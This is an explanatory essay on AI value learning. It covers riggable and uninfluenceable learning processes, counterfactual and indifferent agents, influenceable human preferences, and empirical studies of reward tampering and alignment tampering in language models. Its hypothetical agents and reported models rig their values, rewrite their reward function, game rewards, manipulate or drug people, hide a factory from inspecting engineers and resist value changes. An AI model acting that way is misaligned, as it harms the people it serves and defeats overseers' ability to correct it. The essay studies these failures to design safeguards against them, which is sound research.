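The left side is the credence in u that the agent expects to hold if it does a. Armstrong calls this condition "conservation of expected ethics". As with any evidence, a single answer can move the credence a long way, because only the average is fixed. The condition is closely related to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, under which someone who knows what her probabilities will be tomorrow should adopt them today.

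In the earlier example, the agent knows the programmer will say "cake". Asking would raise its credence in cake to 100%, so the condition requires its credence to be 100% already. The agent will therefore bake the cake whether or not it asks, and it gains nothing by staying silent.

This still isn't enough, as Armstrong shows with statements that mix facts and values. Suppose an agent can make either three of one thing or one of another, but won't learn which is the easy one until just before it acts. If it learns nothing more about values, it will make three of the easy thing, which has an expected value of 1.5 if each option is equally likely to be the moral one. If a reliable source is about to tell it that the moral option is the hard one, the agent would rather not hear this, because it would then have to make one of the hard thing, worth only 1.

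The condition above doesn't catch this case. Cake and death are equally likely to be the hard option, so the agent's credence in each stays at 50% whether it listens or not. What changes is its credence in cake given that cake is hard, which jumps from 50% to 100%. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition to cover every fact h:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u) \mid h, a)\big] = P(C(u) \mid h)$$

An agent that meets this stronger condition, and judges its future actions by its future values, has no reason to avoid learning something if it can do so without giving anything up. It also has no reason to seek information about its values except to make better decisions. Armstrong didn't know how to build such an agent, and suspected that the condition might be too strong to be useful if it had to hold for every h.

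### Doesn't a Bayesian agent obey the condition already?

Conservation of expected evidence is a theorem of probability, so an agent that updates by Bayes' rule should obey it automatically. A commenter on *Cake, or death!* made this objection precise by defining a "possible world" to include what would happen under each strategy the agent might choose, including what the programmer would say if asked. An agent that knows the programmer would say "cake" then knows it is in a cake world whether or not it asks, so the problem seems to disappear.

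This is right about an agent whose hypotheses are set up that way. If the 60/40 agent treats its engineers' opinion as what determines its values, and knows that they would answer "flourishing", it should already be certain of flourishing. But the formula doesn't require this setup. In the original example, a world contains only what actually happens. The agent that doesn't ask is in a third world where the programmer never answers, and the designer has specified that credences stay at 50/50 there.

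A learning rule can look Bayesian without being about any fixed fact. *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020) gives a simple example. Someone tosses a coin and leaves it on a rock. You can visit it in an hour, and you want to know whether it will show heads in two hours. You start with a prior of 1/2 for heads, then treat whichever side you last saw as evidence and update to it. But you can turn the coin over during your visit, so if you plan to leave it heads up, you can predict today that you will end up certain of heads.

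The same post describes an agent that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death, and meets two guards, one who lies and one who tells the truth. It could question one at random, or carefully work out which guard is truthful and question him once it is sure. Either way, it takes the answer as final. The agent can manipulate only the second method, although that method sounds better. Suppose it is nearly sure that the red guard is truthful, expects him to say "cake", and would find death much easier to provide. It can stop investigating just before it would have to question him. If it is powerful enough, it can instead force him to say "death".

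According to the post, asking a randomly chosen guard is learning, because the answer rules out half of the possibilities. If the guard says "cake", either he is truthful and people prefer cake, or he is a liar and they prefer death. The agent may well still serve the wrong preference. A rule can be immune to manipulation without tracking the right fact, and vice versa.

### Learning processes, riggable and influenceable

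Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned these ideas into definitions. Their agent takes n actions and receives an observation after each one, which produces a complete history hₙ. A reward function R gives every complete history a number. A learning process ρ is any rule that turns a complete history into probabilities over reward functions:

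$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

This is essentially the term P(U | h) that Dewey left to the designer. It is deliberately broad, and it covers an agent that writes down its own reward function and then reads it. The agent also has a prior ξ over environments, where an environment μ gives the probability of each observation after each history and action.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines which reward function is correct, or how probable each one is. There must be some rule η, giving probabilities of reward functions for each environment, such that

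$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

The agent uses its history to work out which environment it is in, and that environment determines what it should value. An earlier post, *Uninfluenceable agents*, expressed the same idea by saying that the agent's values depend on an outside fact it cannot control.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent can't change the reward function that it expects to end up with. For a complete history, let e(hₙ) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities at the end of that history. Then from any point hₘ that the agent might reach, the quantity

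$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\,e(h_n)$$

must be the same for every policy π, a policy being a complete plan for choosing actions. If some policy changes it, the process is riggable.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. In an uninfluenceable process, the expected reward function depends only on the environment. By conservation of expected evidence, no policy can shift the agent's expected credence in any environment, so no policy can shift the expected reward function either.

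The paper's running example is a child choosing between careers in banking and medicine. The child asks one parent, either the mother or the father, and adopts whichever reward function that parent names. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the banker function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives 1. The child's beliefs about the parents change while the learning rule stays fixed.

| What the child believes beforehand | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
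|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor" | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Yes | No |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor" | No | No |

If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and either parent can reveal it. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses its own reward function by choosing which parent to ask, rather than learning it. A child that maximises reward will ask the mother, because it then gets a reward of 10 instead of 1.

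The case where the parents answer independently is harder to classify. Asking either one gives a 50% chance of each career, so the child can't shift the average. But no fact about the family determines the right career. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is right. Because it can't tell what the father would have said, it can be certain only if banking is right even when he disagrees. By the same reasoning, a child who asks the father must conclude that being a doctor is right even when the mother disagrees. Banking and being a doctor would then both have to be the right career in the same environment, which is impossible.

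The learning rule is the same in all three rows, so a designer can't tell from it alone whether an agent will be able to rig its values. That also depends on the agent's beliefs about the world, which may change after it is switched on.

### Why unriggable is not enough

When the parents answer independently, the child has nothing to gain by choosing one over the other. But an influenceable process can be harmful in other cases, as in a chess example from Armstrong and colleagues. A coin toss decides which side the agent will play. On heads, it plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. On tails, it plays black and gets the opposite reward function. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides.

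The agent has a 50% chance of wanting white to win whether it leaves things alone or swaps, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent always wants its opponent to win. Against an equal opponent, it might have expected a reward of about 0.5 without the swap, but now it can get close to 1 by losing on purpose.

Armstrong's stronger condition from 2015 would have ruled this out. Given that the coin lands heads, the agent will want white to win if it leaves things alone and black to win if it swaps, so its action changes its values conditional on heads. The definition of unriggable compares only averages from points the agent has already reached, and before the toss, the change in the heads case exactly cancels the change in the tails case.

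Being uninfluenceable isn't sufficient for good behaviour either. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines a process that always assigns probability 1 to a single reward function, which measures how much the agent's human teacher smiles. Nothing can change what the agent values, but it still has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. The two conditions only stop an agent from tampering with how it learns its values, so it may still tamper with people if its reward function rewards that.

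### From unriggable to uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, their Theorem 4. Take any unriggable learning process. There is always another process, with its own set of environments and its own prior, which has three properties:

- the agent expects the same observations after every history and action;
- every complete history leads to the same average reward function;
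- the new process is uninfluenceable.

The average reward function is the same after every history, so the reward that the agent expects from each policy is also the same, and the same policies are optimal.

The proof builds the new process one step at a time, but the child's case shows how it works. Suppose the parents answer independently. We need to assign a reward function to each of the four environments so that the averages come out right. Writing B for the banker function and D for the doctor function, one solution is

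$$\eta(\text{both say banker}) = \tfrac{3}{2}B - \tfrac{1}{2}D$$

$$\eta(\text{both say doctor}) = \tfrac{3}{2}D - \tfrac{1}{2}B$$

$$\eta(\text{they disagree}) = \tfrac{1}{2}B + \tfrac{1}{2}D$$

If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree. The average of ³⁄₂B − ½D and ½B + ½D is B, as the original rule requires. The other three histories work in the same way. This removes the earlier contradiction, because no environment now has to make both banking and medicine certainly right at once. The drawback is a reward function that nobody proposed, in which success as a doctor counts against the child.

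A larger set of environments helps because it gives the designer more values to choose. The original process fixes one average for each history, and there are usually far more possible deterministic environments than histories. Sometimes the extra environments are essential. In a variant, both parents write down their answers, the child chooses whom to listen to, and then it sees both answers. The child then knows which of the four environments it is in, so no averaging remains. If the mother wrote "banker" and the father "doctor", the correct function must be B for a child that chose the mother and D for one that chose the father.

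The theorem still holds, but only with 16 environments. In 12 of them, the child's choice changes what the parents have already written, which is impossible. But when the prior gives all 16 equal weight, these effects cancel out, and the child expects exactly the observations it would have expected anyway.

Applying the construction to the chess player also requires environments where the coin lands heads if the agent leaves the rewards alone and tails if it swaps them. Once these are included, an agent that swaps its reward and then deliberately loses counts as an uninfluenceable learner. The agent behaves the same way under either description, so the theorem offers little reassurance about its behaviour. The theorem does show that the algebraic test for rigging comes very close to the idea of learning a fact, if we allow a wide enough range of possible facts.

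According to *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021), processes that are unriggable but influenceable are unstable and generally collapse when the agent can gain more information. Suppose an aunt tells the child, before it has asked anyone, that its mother favours banking and its father favours medicine. Under the original rule, the child can now choose its career by choosing which parent to ask, so the process has become riggable. Under the replacement rule, the aunt's news fixes the result at ½B + ½D, whichever parent the child asks.

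### Losing by every standard

A riggable agent may do worse than push its values in a convenient direction. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother now costs 1 on both reward functions. This gives four possible scores:

| | Score as a banker | Score as a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask the mother** | 9 | 0 |
| **Ask the father** | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father earns 1 more reward whichever career is right. But the child scores itself as a banker if it asks the mother and as a doctor if it asks the father, so it compares 9 for asking the mother with 1 for asking the father, and asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, which a policy does when some other policy is guaranteed to do better by every reward function the process might select.

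A reader's comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives a more alarming version. An agent can ask a man whether he wants to try heroin, or just give it to him. If it gives him the drug, it will see his ecstasy and adopt a reward function that assigns 5 to giving heroin and 7 to asking. If it asks, he will refuse, and it will adopt a function that assigns −1 to giving heroin and 1 to asking. Asking scores 2 more than giving on both functions, but the agent compares the 5 it would get for giving with the 1 it would get for asking, and gives him the heroin. The commenter found it odd that the agent knows in advance how its own action will change its values. It is odd, and the definition of riggable covers exactly this situation.

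Unriggable processes are safe from this particular failure. Proposition 6 is that an agent which maximises expected reward under an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. The proof is by contradiction, and the table above shows the idea. Draw a line for each reward function between the two policies, say at 9.5 for the banker function and 0.5 for the doctor function. Asking the father always scores above the line and asking the mother always scores below it. Now suppose the process were unriggable, so that the child had the same probability p of ending up as a banker whichever parent it asked. The average height of the line would then be the same for both policies:

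$$9.5\,p + 0.5\,(1 - p)$$

Asking the father would be worth more than this and asking the mother would be worth less, so a child that maximised expected reward could not prefer asking the mother. In the rigged case, p is 1 for the mother and 0 for the father, so the two averages differ and the argument fails.

Armstrong and colleagues prove in Theorem 7 that a learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling leads the agent to sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another without changing the learning, so evidence that pointed to the old function now points to its replacement. The replacement must also respect averages, so that a half-and-half blend of two functions becomes the same blend of their replacements.

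To prove that riggable processes have such a relabelling, they find the latest point at which the agent can still rig the outcome. It has two actions there, a and b, that lead to different expected reward functions. They then choose replacements that all pay exactly 1 more after b than after a, and nothing if the agent does neither. That leaves them free to set the overall level of each function, which they do like this:

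| | Reward after a | Reward after b |
|---|---|---|
| **The function that the agent expects to hold if it does a** | 1 | 2 |
| **The function that the agent expects to hold if it does b** | −1 | 0 |

The agent expects 1 from a and 0 from b, so it chooses a, although b yields more reward under every function in the pool. The other direction follows from Proposition 6. Relabelling an unriggable process leaves it unriggable, so no relabelling can make the agent sacrifice reward with certainty.

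A particular riggable agent may never behave like this, since the relabelled functions could be very different from the ones its designers intended. For example, without the extra penalty for asking the mother, the child who rigs its career gets 10 and gives up nothing as a banker. The theorem shows that only the particular rewards protect such an agent, not the way it learns.

The agent would not regard any of this as a mistake, because it is consistently maximising a single fixed reward function, which gives each history the score that the agent would award itself at the end of it. The child who gives something up to ask its mother is maximising a function worth 9 for asking her and 1 for asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this combined function does not show whether the learning process behind it is riggable, so a designer has to examine the process itself.

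Designers of an unriggable learning process must settle a great deal beforehand, down to what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

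## How can the evidence about values be protected from the agent?

The second of the five criteria was that only a designated class of events, such as human feedback, should count as evidence about values. Listing those events isn't enough, because the agent can cause them. In *Proper value learning through indifference*, Armstrong imagines an AI that is allowed to update its values "only when talking with Mr and Mrs Programmer". The AI could pressure the programmers, or replace them with constructs that pass its own test for being human and give the answers it wants.

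A designer can either define the evidence so that the agent's actions will not change what it shows, or let the agent affect its values but remove any reason to do so.

### The reward that would have been written

Armstrong and colleagues explain the first approach with an envelope. Suppose we tell a new agent to maximise the reward function that someone wrote and put in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change what that person wrote, so its learning process is uninfluenceable. If we tell it to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour's time, it can write its own reward function and put that in. But we could tell it to maximise the reward function that the envelope would have contained in an hour's time if we had never switched the agent on. It can still put its own note in the envelope, but the note is no evidence about what would otherwise have been there.

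The same method makes any learning process ρ uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy π, such as doing nothing, and defines the probability of each reward function R in each environment μ as

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\,P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

For a given environment, we list every complete history that the default policy could produce, along with its probability. The original learning process assigns probabilities to reward functions given each history, and we average these, weighting each history by its probability. The result depends on the environment and the default policy, but not on what the agent does.

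The agent can still learn, because its observations are evidence about which environment it is in. Suppose the 60/40 agent thinks there is a 40% chance that its engineers, left alone, would write "flourishing". Its credence in flourishing can change if it overhears them discussing what to write before it has interfered. But if it bribes them to write "paperclips", and they would take the bribe whatever they really thought, that credence stays at 40%.

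### A test in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested this method on a version of the child who asks a parent for career advice. The agent moves around a four-by-three grid. The father is one square west of the starting point and the mother is two squares east. Money, worth 10 on the banker function, is one square north, and a stethoscope, worth 1 on the doctor function, is one square south. Each move subtracts 0.1 from both functions.

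The standard agent assigns each reward function a probability of 50% until it visits a parent, then adopts the function that parent names. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so it treats whatever she would say as correct. Both agents learned by Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each action leads to in each situation. The researchers ran each set-up 1,000 times and scored both agents by the mother's answer.

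| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, and are equally likely to say either | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent also ends up there, but first walks to the mother and back to get the answer it wants, because its rule counts only answers it has actually heard.

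When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids them and takes the money. It scores 4.9 by its own estimate because it still gives the banker function a 50% probability, but under the doctor function it has only incurred the penalty for a move.

When the parents answer independently, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer, and it expects to earn 5.2. But half the time the mother would have disagreed and the agent gets −0.3, so it averages 2.45.

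That last comparison depends on treating the mother as the authority. If the default policy had been to ask the father, the two agents would have behaved alike. The case where both parents say "doctor" is stronger evidence for the method, because the standard agent pursues money even though neither parent would tell it to.

### Which paths lead from an action to a reward?

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use diagrams to work out when an agent has a reason to tamper. Arrows show what can affect what, and different symbols mark the agent's decisions, its rewards and everything else. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. If there is no such path, making the agent more capable won't give it that reason. A path doesn't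 prove that the agent has a reason, because the effect it represents might be zero.

Their running example is a grid of rocks and diamonds. The user wants the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the reward function in place mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two squares that act as switches, one for rocks and one for diamonds, and flip the reward for each between −1 and +1. Different designs lead to different behaviour:

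| What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| Whatever reward it will receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Its current reward function, taking account of how later changes would affect its behaviour | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| Its current reward function, planning as if that function will never change | Doesn't avoid the user or touch the switches, and collects diamonds |
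| A hidden intended function, with the user's corrections as evidence | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| The function that would have resulted from a safe default policy | Predicts the user's correction and collects diamonds |

The last two agents are uninfluenceable learners. In their diagrams, every path from the user's feedback to a reward runs through the agent's own later actions, so the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. This assumes, among other things, that the agent learns nothing about the rest of the world from the feedback. If the user's corrections also revealed where the diamonds were, the agent would have another reason to provoke them.

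Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that wants more informative feedback might forcefully interrogate the user. Protecting the reward function also doesn't protect the observations that feed into it. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on what the camera shows. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs accurately.

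The two uninfluenceable learners also have different weaknesses. An agent that treats corrections as evidence needs to know how likely each correction is under each possible intention, including corrections that the agent has corrupted. It never observes the intended function, so it can't learn these likelihoods from experience and the designer must supply them. If they are wrong, the agent may ignore a valid correction. The counterfactual agent can learn from experience what causes people's corrections, but its predictions are reliable only if those causes would have worked the same way had it followed the default policy.

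### Can reward be evidence about values?

People also seem to treat some of their experiences as evidence about what they value. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, propose that the brain's reward signals are this evidence. Their example is someone who eats escamoles for the first time, enjoys them, and concludes that they are good. She then learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted, and lowers her estimate of how good they are. Later she realises that she would feel disgusted by any insect in her mouth, so she raises her estimate part of the way back.

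Statisticians call this last step explaining away. Suppose she starts with a 30% credence that she doesn't really value escamoles. If she has a 90% chance of feeling disgust at a food she doesn't value and a 10% chance at one she does, feeling it raises that credence to 79%. But if her aversion to insects makes those chances 99% and 95%, the credence rises only to 31%.

An agent that reasons this way has little to gain from tampering with its reward. If it presses its own reward button, it knows the press caused the reward, so the reward is no evidence about its values. The box-opening system reasoned similarly when it treated its choice of box as an intervention. But the agent needs an accurate account of where its rewards come from, and motivated reasoning can distort that account. For example, a person who wants to keep a bad habit can dismiss her guilt as the product of a strict upbringing.

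One objection is that our values change and we don't discover them. Someone who is disappointed by a food may have learned about the food and nothing about her values. Someone who drops the cause she championed as a teenager may simply care about different things now. A follow-up post, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, accepts part of this. It argues that values are fictional in that they don't represent a physical thing in the outside world, and that we see them only through reward signals, as we see Harry Potter only through pages and screens. It argues that we can still have beliefs about values and learn more about them, as we can about Harry Potter.

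This allows learning, but it makes tampering harder to define. If the rewards aren't evidence of any underlying values, two people can agree on every reward a drug user has received and still disagree about whether the drug expressed his values or corrupted the reward signal. A designer who wants an AI to disregard corrupted rewards would have to decide in advance which causes count as corruption.

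### Making the agent indifferent

If an agent's values change, and there is no fact about them to discover, the designer can still try to make the agent indifferent to the change. Armstrong introduces the idea with a charity donor. You give £10 a day to one charity, and I want you to give it to another that you consider a tenth as effective. If I give £9 a day to your charity and you give £10 to mine, the result is worth as much to you as before, so you should be indifferent to the switch.

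With an artificial agent, the designer can add the compensation directly to its utility. Suppose the agent's current utility function is v, new evidence will change it to w, and C stands for compensation from earlier changes. The agent's overall utility U then changes as follows:

$$U = v + C \;\longrightarrow\; U = w + \mathbb{E}(v \mid v \to v) - \mathbb{E}(w \mid v \to w) + C$$

The first expectation is what the agent would have achieved, measured by the old function, if it had kept that function. The second is what it expects to achieve, measured by the new function, after the change.

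Suppose an agent that values paperclips expects to score 100 if it keeps valuing them, and 30 on the flourishing function if its engineers switch it to that function. After the switch, its expected overall utility is 30 + 100 − 30 = 100, the same as if nothing had changed. Preparing in advance to score 80 on flourishing wouldn't help, because the formula would then subtract 80. The agent also couldn't gain by steering the engineers towards a third function.

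An earlier version of the formula failed because it subtracted the old function's expected value after the change, E(v | v → w). If the new function was the old one with 10 subtracted from the value of every outcome, the agent would resist the change because it would lose 10, even though it would behave exactly as before.

The corrected formula has its own drawback. Until the agent's values change, it plans as if it will keep them. Suppose it can make three paperclips today or ten tomorrow, and the engineers will switch its values tonight. It waits, because the compensation counts the ten paperclips the agent would have made with its old values. In the morning it no longer wants paperclips, so it makes none.

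A reader objected that such an agent would accept changes from a saboteur as readily as from its engineers. Armstrong replied that compensation applies only to changes made in a specified way, such as through certain conversations with certain people, and that the agent would resist any others. The designer must still describe the right conversations and people, and if the description is bad, the agent's values will change badly. Another reader argued that the method is practical for an early AI because an input controlled by programmers is much easier to specify than a true utility function.

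### Aggregating present and future utilities

An indifferent agent neither resists nor welcomes a change of values. The philosopher Goldstein wants an agent that has a reason to accept the change. He adapts Richard Pettigrew's theory of choice for people whose desires change, in which an agent maximises a weighted average of its present and future utility functions.

Suppose an AI that values each paperclip at 1 has already made 500. It will make 500 more if it keeps its values, or 500 staples if it instead accepts a function that values each staple at 10.

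| | Present function | Future function | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep paperclip values** | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Switch to staple values** | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |

A standard agent compares 1,000 with 500 and refuses to switch, whereas Goldstein's agent compares 1,000 with 2,750 and accepts. But Goldstein's agent would also like to switch to a function that values each paperclip at 10, and it would manipulate people into giving it that function. The choice of unit doesn't affect what an agent with a single utility function does, but it determines which values Goldstein's agent wants to have. Compensation avoids this problem because multiplying the new function by ten also multiplies the amount subtracted by ten.

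Goldstein considers two remedies. The first is to give less weight to more generous future functions. In the example, a weight of about 0.89 on the present function makes both options worth 1,000. This removes the incentive to manipulate people, but it leaves the agent indifferent again, so it has no reason to accept the change.

The second is to use the average only for actions that take little effort, and to judge all other actions by present values. People can then make approved changes easy and other changes difficult. This might stop an elaborate plan to deceive the engineers, but Goldstein acknowledges that the agent could still try many small, easy forms of influence.

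### Correcting the agent while it is running

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process open to correction at run time will almost certainly be riggable. This applies even when the corrections are sensible. Suppose engineers will inspect the 60/40 agent's work tomorrow and replace its learning rule if they find anything alarming. If the agent builds its factory in the open, it expects to get a new rule, and if it hides the factory, it expects to keep the old one. The process is riggable because the agent's choice changes the reward function it expects to end up with.

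The counterfactual method removes the incentive to hide the factory, because the agent considers only what the engineers would have done if it had followed the default policy. But under that policy there would have been no factory, so they would have found nothing alarming and left the rule unchanged. The agent therefore ignores the correction they actually make. Everitt and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of counterfactual agents. It is a serious drawback because people often don't know what they object to until they see it, and evidence unaffected by the agent's actions can't include people's reactions to them.

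This makes mistakes in the original definitions harder to fix. In the gridworld, asking a parent means entering a square. In a real household, the designer would have to decide whether reading the mother's diary counts as asking her, and whether a stepfather counts as a parent. If the designer gets this wrong, correcting the definition later would make the process riggable.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. The agent would use an uninfluenceable process to learn its reward function, but plan as if nobody will change that process. It could then prepare for the updates it expects without resisting a user who replaces the process. But it also wouldn't protect the process from accidents. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the original process or later changes to it are more likely to go wrong.

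### When people's preferences change

All these methods assume that people's answers are worth protecting, but an AI may change what people want as well as what they say. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine an AI that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob would rate this at −100 at first, but at 100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. An AI that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, as he rates it at each moment, accepts the initial loss because it comes out ahead by the third round.

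Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences an AI should serve:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards the AI for making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores any earlier objections to being influenced |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in the preferences the person started with |
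| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that development, and can still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must leave the development of preferences unchanged | May leave the AI able to do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable and still permits clickbait |
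| Privileged reward | One chosen set of preferences | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set of preferences the person could have, none of which may rate the AI's policy below inaction | May permit only inaction |

The natural-shifts objective applies the counterfactual method to people. It scores each moment by the preferences the person would have had if the AI had done nothing, so the AI can't gain by changing the preferences used for scoring, but it may still change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but left alone he would never pursue it, and if he became a poet he would hate it. Under this objective, the AI should push him into poetry and keep him there, because without the AI he would still have wanted to be a poet.

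Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback is close to the final-reward objective, because people rate each answer after reading it. This can therefore reward a model for flattering people or hiding information from them. No formula will separate good influence from bad in general, because the mathematics of Bob's case would also fit a case where the influence seems desirable. Carroll and colleagues suspect there may be no definitive answer, but they note that people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

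### Do trained models interfere with their feedback?

The evidence from real systems is limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function in a new task, without being trained to. They did so less than 1% of the time, but further training against gaming didn't eliminate the behaviour. According to the review, the training conditions were artificial, and it remains uncertain whether models would do this in more natural ones.

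*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on text versions of small grid environments designed for safety research. Leading models often earned a high visible reward while failing a hidden objective, and in one environment a model appeared safe only because it had misunderstood the situation. Reinforcement learning didn't correct these failures in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. However, most of this evidence concerns gaming a badly chosen reward, which is different from tampering with the reward's source.

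*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) comes closer to the problem of protecting feedback. In the usual training method, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second predicts people will choose. The people may be honest, but the model being trained supplies the answers they compare.

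The researchers trained a model so that, when a prompt contained the phrase "can you", it gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1, standing in for human judges, ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the pairs, the preferred answer mentioned AI and the rejected one didn't, while the reverse happened in only 0.12%. A survey of people gave similar results, 36% and 1.3%.

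When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the one with it 77% of the time. After further training against this reward model, the share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 19% to 100%. In a simpler test, picking the best of several answers also amplified nine other biases, including promotion of particular brands and a tendency towards self-preservation.

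The experiment shows that restricting evidence to human judgements isn't enough if the agent chooses what people judge. Reward models trained on other data didn't solve the problem either, because choosing the better answers still meant choosing the biased ones. Hahm and colleagues propose a way to detect the pattern, but none of the existing remedies they tried fully removed the bias without making the answers worse. The experiment doesn't show that models learn to link quality with bias by themselves, because the researchers built in that link.

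## Why does maximising expected utility stake everything on one hypothesis?

An agent can learn from sound evidence, reach the right credences, and still act on them in an alarming way. The agent with 60% credence in paperclips and 40% in human flourishing may turn the whole universe into paperclips if it maximises expected utility. Whether it does depends on how quickly returns diminish under each hypothesis and on the units in which the agent measures those returns.

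### The all-or-nothing calculation

Suppose the agent can divide the universe's resources however it likes. It gives a share x to paperclips and the rest to human flourishing. The result is worth x on the paperclip hypothesis and 1 − x on the flourishing hypothesis, so both utilities run in a straight line from 0 to 1. The mixture is then

$$M(x) = 0.6x + 0.4(1 - x) = 0.4 + 0.2x$$

Each additional 1% of the universe that goes to paperclips adds 0.002 to the mixture, and the last 1% adds as much as the first, so the agent chooses x = 1. It would do the same with credences of 51% and 49%, because its choice depends only on the sign of the slope.

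As with the factory and the hospital, the answer also depends on the unit. If we multiply every number in the flourishing function by k, the mixture becomes

$$M(x) = 0.4k + (0.6 - 0.4k)\,x$$

The slope is positive when k is below 1.5 and negative when k is above it, so the agent makes only paperclips at k = 1.4 and none at k = 1.6. We cannot determine the right value of k from either utility function.

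Maximising the mixture gives the same result here as following the likeliest hypothesis, but the two rules can differ. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue against the second rule, which they call My Favorite Theory, partly because its result depends on how finely we divide the hypotheses. Suppose the agent splits "paperclips" into two versions that differ only in some trivial case, and gives each a credence of 30%. Flourishing, at 40%, then becomes its favourite. The mixture barely changes, because the two versions agree about almost everything.

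The rules also differ when a good compromise is available. MacAskill and colleagues describe Rebecca, who is equally confident in the view that a good life consists of pleasure and the view that it consists of self-realisation. She can have either one with almost none of the other, or take a middle path and give up only one cocktail and one morning of contemplation. If the middle path scores 0.99 on both views, it averages 0.99, while each extreme averages about 0.5.

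The 60/40 agent would accept a much poorer compromise than Rebecca's. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) considers an option worth 0.7 on the likelier hypothesis and 0.5 on the other. For the 60/40 agent this scores 0.62, just above the 0.6 it gets from pursuing the likelier hypothesis alone. He also considers an option worth 1.5 on the likelier hypothesis and −0.1 on the other. This scores 0.86, so the agent would take it even though it does harm by the standards of the less likely hypothesis.

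### Diminishing returns

Straight lines are often the wrong model. If the first tenth of the universe does more good than the last tenth, the agent may do better by splitting its resources. Suppose utility on each hypothesis is the square root of the share that hypothesis receives. The agent then shifts resources until a little more would add the same amount on either side:

$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{x}} = \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{1 - x}}$$

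This gives x = 9/13, or about 69%. Other curves give other splits:

| How utility grows with the share | Share for paperclips | Share for paperclips if the flourishing unit doubles |
|---|---|---|
| In a straight line | 100% | 0% |
| As the share to the power 0.9 | 98% | 5% |
| As the square root of the share | 69% | 36% |
| As the logarithm of the share | 60% | 43% |

The agent hedges here without a rule that requires fairness. The curves also reduce the effect of the unit, though they don't remove it. The logarithm is awkward because it falls to minus infinity as the share falls to zero, so the agent would refuse any gamble with even a tiny chance of leaving one hypothesis with nothing.

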